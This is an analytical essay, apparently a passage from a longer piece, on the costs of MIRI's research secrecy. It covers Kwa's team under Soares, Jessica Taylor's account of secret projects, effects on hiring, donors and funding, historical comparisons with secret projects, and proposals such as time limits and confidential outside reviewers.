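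Soares kept most of his specific ideas from the team because he thought the ideas were close to capabilities insights. In the conversation that Bird Concept and colleagues published, Kwa said that, as he understood it, Soares saw some benefit in telling the team more but thought that good researchers could manage without his ideas and that this team was too unlikely to succeed to justify the risk. This reasoning leaves out the possibility that sharing the ideas would have raised the team's chance of success. Kwa thought full access to them would probably have helped, though he wasn't sure.

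The team's main rule was that members could share their own ideas outside the project as they saw fit but needed Soares's approval to share his. This was hard to apply because the project was meant to teach them Soares's way of thinking. If an insight builds on five earlier ideas, each with a 30% chance of having come from Soares, the chance that none came from him is only 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Kwa said that before sharing anything, the team would have needed a long conversation about which ideas it drew on and where they came from. In practice this discouraged members from sharing at all, so the rule restricted far more than intended.

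Even in the published conversation, Kwa left out some of what he had learned about research methods because he wasn't sure what Soares would allow. He also said he had never heard some of Soares's reasons for expecting a sharp left turn, the subject the team was formed to study.

Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard Buck Shlegeris's criticism sooner. Shlegeris, who had helped MIRI recruit in 2018, mainly argued that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for it to find easy discoveries that everyone else had missed. By the time Kwa heard this, he had put in the equivalent of about seven and a half months of full-time work. If he had heard it after two months and left, he would have saved about five and a half months. That is probably an upper limit, since a critic at two months would have had less information, and Kwa did learn something in the remaining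 time.

Kwa also named causes that had little to do with secrecy. Apart from Barnett, who had a master's degree in physics, nobody on the team had more than about a year and a half of research experience. The six-week cycle made feedback slow. The team often chose problems that turned out to be intractable or irrelevant, and members spent little time reading earlier work on the symbolic reasoning systems they were studying. Kwa also said that they voiced less disagreement because Soares became visibly distressed when he thought they were mistaken. An open project can survive some of these problems because outsiders will raise objections that the team doesn't.

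Soares replied that the account left out how the arrangement began. As he remembered it, Hebbar asked him to mentor the group, and he was happy to provide money but reluctant to give much of his time. They settled for occasional mentoring, with regret on both sides. He added that his hopes had not been the main reason for the project, and that if he had seen a way to solve alignment through small experiments on language models, he would have been doing them.

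Kwa's teammates remembered the project differently.

| Team member | What came of the project | What got in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa | Disappointing output, though he learned to think more concretely | Too much caution about sharing, inexperience, poor communication |
| Barnett | Little concrete progress, but lessons that are hard to learn elsewhere | Months spent on work that Soares didn't think promising |
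| Jeremy Gillen | No part of alignment solved, but he learned more than at any other time in his life | Poor communication, which roughly halved the team's speed |
| Hebbar | A research direction he was still pursuing, and which he credited to the mentoring | Nothing he wished to discuss |

Gillen thought the secrecy rules were basically reasonable, so they can't fully explain Kwa's frustration. But secrecy is hard to separate from the poor communication that three of the four complained about, because a mentor who withholds most of his ideas is bound to be harder to understand. Barnett's lost months may have had another cause, since he suspected that Soares had avoided telling the team what to work on, either to test its judgement or because he thought such instructions rarely go well.

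### Secrets between colleagues

MIRI's 2018 policy was meant to let researchers talk freely inside the institute and worry about publication later. Jessica Taylor, a researcher there from 2015 to 2017, described a much more closed workplace in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, ran workshops with MIRI.) She wrote that as MIRI's leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner, many of her colleagues began secret projects, and she learned almost nothing about them. MIRI told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. It told them to describe their work to an executive instead, who could introduce people with similar projects.

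With 20 researchers, that executive would have to consider 190 pairs of people, and would probably understand each project less well than the people doing it.

Taylor left before the 2018 announcement, so her account doesn't show how the later policy worked. MIRI may have relaxed its internal rules by then. But Kwa said he had heard other former employees complain about having to build one piece of something without knowing what it was for.

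Taylor also wrote that people discouraged her from publishing a blog post on when advanced AI might arrive, because discussing the question seriously might make it arrive sooner. She later published similar forecasts and invited readers to judge how dangerous they were. In October 2017 she had a psychiatric crisis, and she thought that more than a year of being encouraged to see such ordinary acts as possible threats to the world had contributed to it. A psychiatrist who commented on her account blamed influences from outside MIRI instead. Public comments can't establish what caused one person's illness, but a group that tells its staff that careless words could help end the world should expect some of them to become very distressed.

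Soares replied that he believed Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but that he felt misunderstood in several places. His example concerned a plan for using advanced AI. He didn't dispute the rule about asking colleagues.

Other readers argued about whether that rule was unusual. One pointed out that it would be normal in classified government work, where people share information only with those who need it and may not be able to admit that a project exists. Another explained that restricting information this way doesn't insult anyone's character, because even trustworthy people occasionally make mistakes.

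A critic of the rule replied that it protected very little. It hid only who was working on a secret project, and nobody could work out a new AI technique from that. MIRI could have let people say they had a secret project without saying what it was. This seems right for a small research institute.

The government comparison also supports some of Taylor's concerns. One commenter assumed that military and intelligence organizations provide someone with clearance whom staff can talk to about problems at work. Others, including one who had done classified work at an American company, replied that staff may hide mental health or money troubles for fear of losing their clearance. Governments accept that risk to protect information they are sure is dangerous, while MIRI was protecting ideas it thought might be dangerous.

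### Hiring for work that applicants can't see

MIRI's 2018 announcement also advertised jobs. MIRI invited engineers to join research whose technical details it wouldn't describe, and suggested that anyone who wasn't excited by its work on logical induction or decision theory probably wouldn't like the new projects either. Applicants therefore had to judge the undisclosed research by MIRI's older public work.

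MIRI tried to make up for this by meeting people. It ran four-and-a-half-day workshops for computer scientists who Shlegeris thought were probably good enough to hire, and in the summer of 2018 it took on six interns and 30 fellows. A reviewer of AI safety charities later credited the workshops with hires at MIRI and elsewhere, so these efforts seem to have partly worked. But within a few years an employee described a continuing shortage of people who could produce promising new ideas about alignment or run a large project mostly on their own. Such people are rare everywhere, so it is hard to know how much secrecy contributed to the shortage.

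Secrecy can also attract people with mistaken expectations. Kwa joined partly because he thought Soares might understand dangers that everyone else in alignment was neglecting. He later found that researchers at ARC, another alignment group, were already thinking about these dangers. If he had been able to read Soares's ideas, he might have discovered this before he took the job.

Some of the damage to recruitment would appear only after several years. One reader of MIRI's announcement observed that a student who might join in five years prepares by reading what the institute has already published. If there is little new to read, the student may prepare for different work, and MIRI will never know it lost an applicant.

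Secrecy can also lead existing staff to quit, as reportedly happened in OpenAI's economic research. But those researchers apparently objected to commercial secrecy, and people who join a safety group knowing its rules may be more willing to accept them.

### What outside researchers lost

MIRI wasn't very worried about depriving other researchers of its insights, and one long-standing supporter gave reasons to agree. The supporter said most of the time they had spent on MIRI's technical papers was wasted, because the papers were too confusing for them to see any larger plan. Hardly anyone built on the formal papers MIRI had prepared for a conference in Puerto Rico. The supporter understood the research only after MIRI published *Embedded Agency*, a 2018 series of posts explaining its older research problems, and found it more useful than years of papers.

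However, a few outsiders had engaged with the work, including Christiano and the researchers Wei Dai and Stuart Armstrong. According to the same supporter, Christiano and Dai had said they didn't see why MIRI's approach would succeed. They hadn't shown that it would fail, and the supporter thought MIRI had lost little by no longer hearing their doubts. But the programme MIRI began in 2017 largely failed, so closer scrutiny from well-informed sceptics might have helped a good deal.

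The charity reviewer thought MIRI was also becoming isolated from academic research. Secrecy had probably made this worse. In 2019 two philosophers criticised functional decision theory, MIRI's account of how a rational agent should choose. The reviewer thought that their main objections failed, but that the two had convincingly shown that MIRI's researchers misunderstood some of the academic work they criticised. MIRI answered that a leading philosophy journal had just accepted one of its papers on the subject.

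Functional decision theory was public, so secrecy didn't cause that misunderstanding. Navaie's review of ten alignment papers suggests that publishing doesn't guarantee useful criticism. But a group that publishes may hear about its mistakes from strangers, while a secretive group has to arrange for outside criticism.

### How donors judge silence

A charity reviewer tried to compare what each AI safety group produced in 2019 with what it spent, but found this nearly impossible for MIRI. The reviewer accepted that saving the world might require secret research, and that donors shouldn't push a group into revealing something dangerous. But a group might also be silent because it had nothing worth publishing, enjoyed feeling that it had exciting secrets, or was doing something wrong. Talented people have often spent years in isolation on pointless work. The reviewer didn't accuse MIRI of any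 of this, but a donor couldn't rule it out.

Suppose a donor thinks a group is equally likely to be making real progress or none. If groups that make progress publish something good 90% of the time, and the others do so 20% of the time, a good publication raises the donor's confidence to 82% and silence lowers it to 11%. If both kinds of group keep everything secret, the donor's confidence stays at 50%. Secrecy therefore hurts productive groups and protects unproductive ones, so donors have a reason to be wary of any group that asks to keep its work secret.

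MIRI's supporter answered that the institute had been careful long before it kept anything from donors. It had spent almost six months deciding whether to release logical induction. The supporter had also never relied on academics to check its work, and had donated because MIRI's leaders seemed to think clearly about AI risk. This answer gives someone who already knows MIRI a reason to keep trusting it, but it won't persuade a new donor.

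MIRI's own reports were the main evidence left. MIRI said its progress in 2019 had been slower than expected, but the reviewer gave this little weight because groups differ so much in how optimistic they like to sound. The statement deserved more weight, since a group trying to impress donors has little reason to report disappointing results.

MIRI could also show progress without revealing its methods by solving a problem that outsiders already knew about. In 2018 MIRI said that Soares, while working mainly on the secret research, had come across a solution to the original version of its "tiling agents" problem, which is about how an AI could justify trusting a successor that reasons as it does. MIRI promised a paper soon, "or, at least, eventually". About a year later, the supporter noted that the paper still hadn't appeared.

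MIRI's secrecy matters more now that it spends most of its effort warning the public, partly because it thinks alignment research has been too slow. Readers can examine the rest of the field's research, but they have to take MIRI's word for much of what it tried and why it didn't work. A detailed account of that failure might be some of MIRI's best evidence for its warning.

### Whether the money dried up

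MIRI's fear of losing donors did not come true in the first few years.

| Year | MIRI's spending |
|---|---|
| 2018 | $3.75 million |
| 2019 | $6 million |
| 2020 | $7.7 million |
| 2022 | $5.4 million |
| 2024 | $5.6 million (projected) |

MIRI's spending rose by 60% in the first full year of its secrecy policy. At the end of 2019 it held $9.35 million in cash and pledges, enough for about 1.4 years. In 2020 it spent about $900,000 more than planned. MIRI says it needed no formal fundraiser between 2019 and 2024 because of major support in 2020 and 2021. Its spending fell after 2020 because it was cutting back its alignment research and rethinking its strategy. It expected to finish 2024 with $16 million, enough for just over two years, partly because its investments had a good year.

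These figures don't rule out a loss of funding from secrecy, because MIRI might have raised more if it had kept publishing. MIRI also adopted the policy when money had become less of a constraint, so it could risk disappointing some donors.

MIRI was probably also benefiting from its earlier openness. Two people discussing the charity review recalled that Open Philanthropy had thought poorly of MIRI's research until the logical induction paper, then made a substantial donation because of it. A new group that kept everything secret from the start would have no such paper to show. Conjecture, which adopted its policy within months of starting, was soon short of money for alignment research. It didn't blame the policy, and a young company might struggle to raise money for basic research for many other reasons.

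At the end of 2024, MIRI didn't know whether the donors who had paid for its alignment research would also pay for public communication. One reader of its update found barely any detail about the year's work and asked why anyone should choose MIRI over other groups. A member of MIRI's communications team agreed that the update lacked detail, pointed to other publications, and said donors could reasonably wait until MIRI made a proper request. The missing details were mostly about new teams and unfinished projects rather than secret research, but donors to a secretive group are likely to ask every year why they should choose it over others.

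### What older secret projects suggest

In 1989 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued that secret technical projects are bad at correcting mistakes. He distinguished ordinary errors, which people can fix without embarrassing anyone important, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people want to keep for money, politics or prestige. Rivals in open science attack cherished errors in journals and at meetings, but only insiders can object in a secret project, and the more powerful side tends to win. Kantrowitz's argument applies most strongly to ambitious projects, which usually need several false starts and changes of direction.

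He thought secrecy could work well for a short time, while people still had the habits they had learned in open science. On this view, the Manhattan Project succeeded partly because its scientists had only recently stopped publishing, and the same secrecy would have done more damage if it had lasted for decades.

One of Kantrowitz's few examples was the National Security Agency (NSA), which had objected to open research on codes because a handful of mathematicians might alert other countries to weaknesses in their own codes. He pointed out that the NSA was in effect admitting that those countries' secret agencies could miss what a small group working openly would find.

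A critic of his argument gave counterexamples. The NSA probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, years before anyone published it. Early silence among nuclear physicists may have given the Manhattan Project a decisive lead. Secret agencies and defence contractors have worked for decades without any obvious decline, which suggests that the harm from secrecy stays steady rather than growing.

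The successful projects could check their results without outside reviewers, by seeing whether a cipher resisted an attack or a bomb exploded. MIRI had no comparable test. It was trying to become less confused about intelligence, and it acknowledged in 2018 that people would have to judge its progress mostly by abstract arguments, with little support from demonstrations. Research like that depends heavily on critics to find errors that tests would reveal in other fields. Kwa's team also lacked such tests, and he felt that it learned very little from the directions it abandoned.

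### Making secrecy cheaper

Some of these problems come from vague rules, and a group could reduce them without revealing anything important. When Soares first explained the ideas he wanted to restrict, he could have written them down and let the team treat everything else as its own. The list would have been sensitive but short, and members could have checked a new insight against it in minutes instead of reconstructing where each part came from. Staff could also say openly that they have a secret project, so they could decline questions without pretending or avoiding their colleagues.

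A time limit would deal with secrets that people keep mainly because nobody has reconsidered them. Each restriction might end after two years unless someone gave a reason to renew it. Kwa said he worried less about sharing most of his team's work once it had gone a year without an impressive result, and a time limit would give researchers in that position permission to share. But researchers like MIRI's might say less in private conversations if they knew their words could become public in two years. Letting speakers renew restrictions on their own words would ease some of that worry.

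*A quick list of some problems in ai alignment as a field* suggests gathering the best researchers in one organization where they share their work with each other but not with outsiders. Several small teams there could try different approaches and criticise one another without publishing. It argues that MIRI could have been that organization but fell short. This would have helped Kwa, whose team had few experienced colleagues to consult. However, more people would have known each secret, and colleagues who share an employer may also share its blind spots.

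Outside reviewers who promise confidentiality would be a better check on those blind spots. Shlegeris, whom MIRI already knew, found problems in one conversation that the team had missed for most of a year. A group could schedule such a review two or three months into every secret project and choose a reviewer who doubts the approach. The same reviewer could tell donors whether the group was making progress, without revealing what it had found. Donors would have to trust the reviewer, so it would help if they chose and paid for one themselves.

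Kwa proposed working openly until the results became impressive and only then going private. A team could lower the risk of going private too late by deciding in advance what would count as impressive, such as solving a problem that other researchers had failed to solve, and by asking someone outside the team to judge when that had happened. The proposal suits beginners best, because their early ideas are the least likely to be dangerous and the most likely to need correcting. It wouldn't have persuaded Soares to reveal ideas he already considered close to capabilities insights, but it would have let Kwa's team show its work to people like Shlegeris from the first month.
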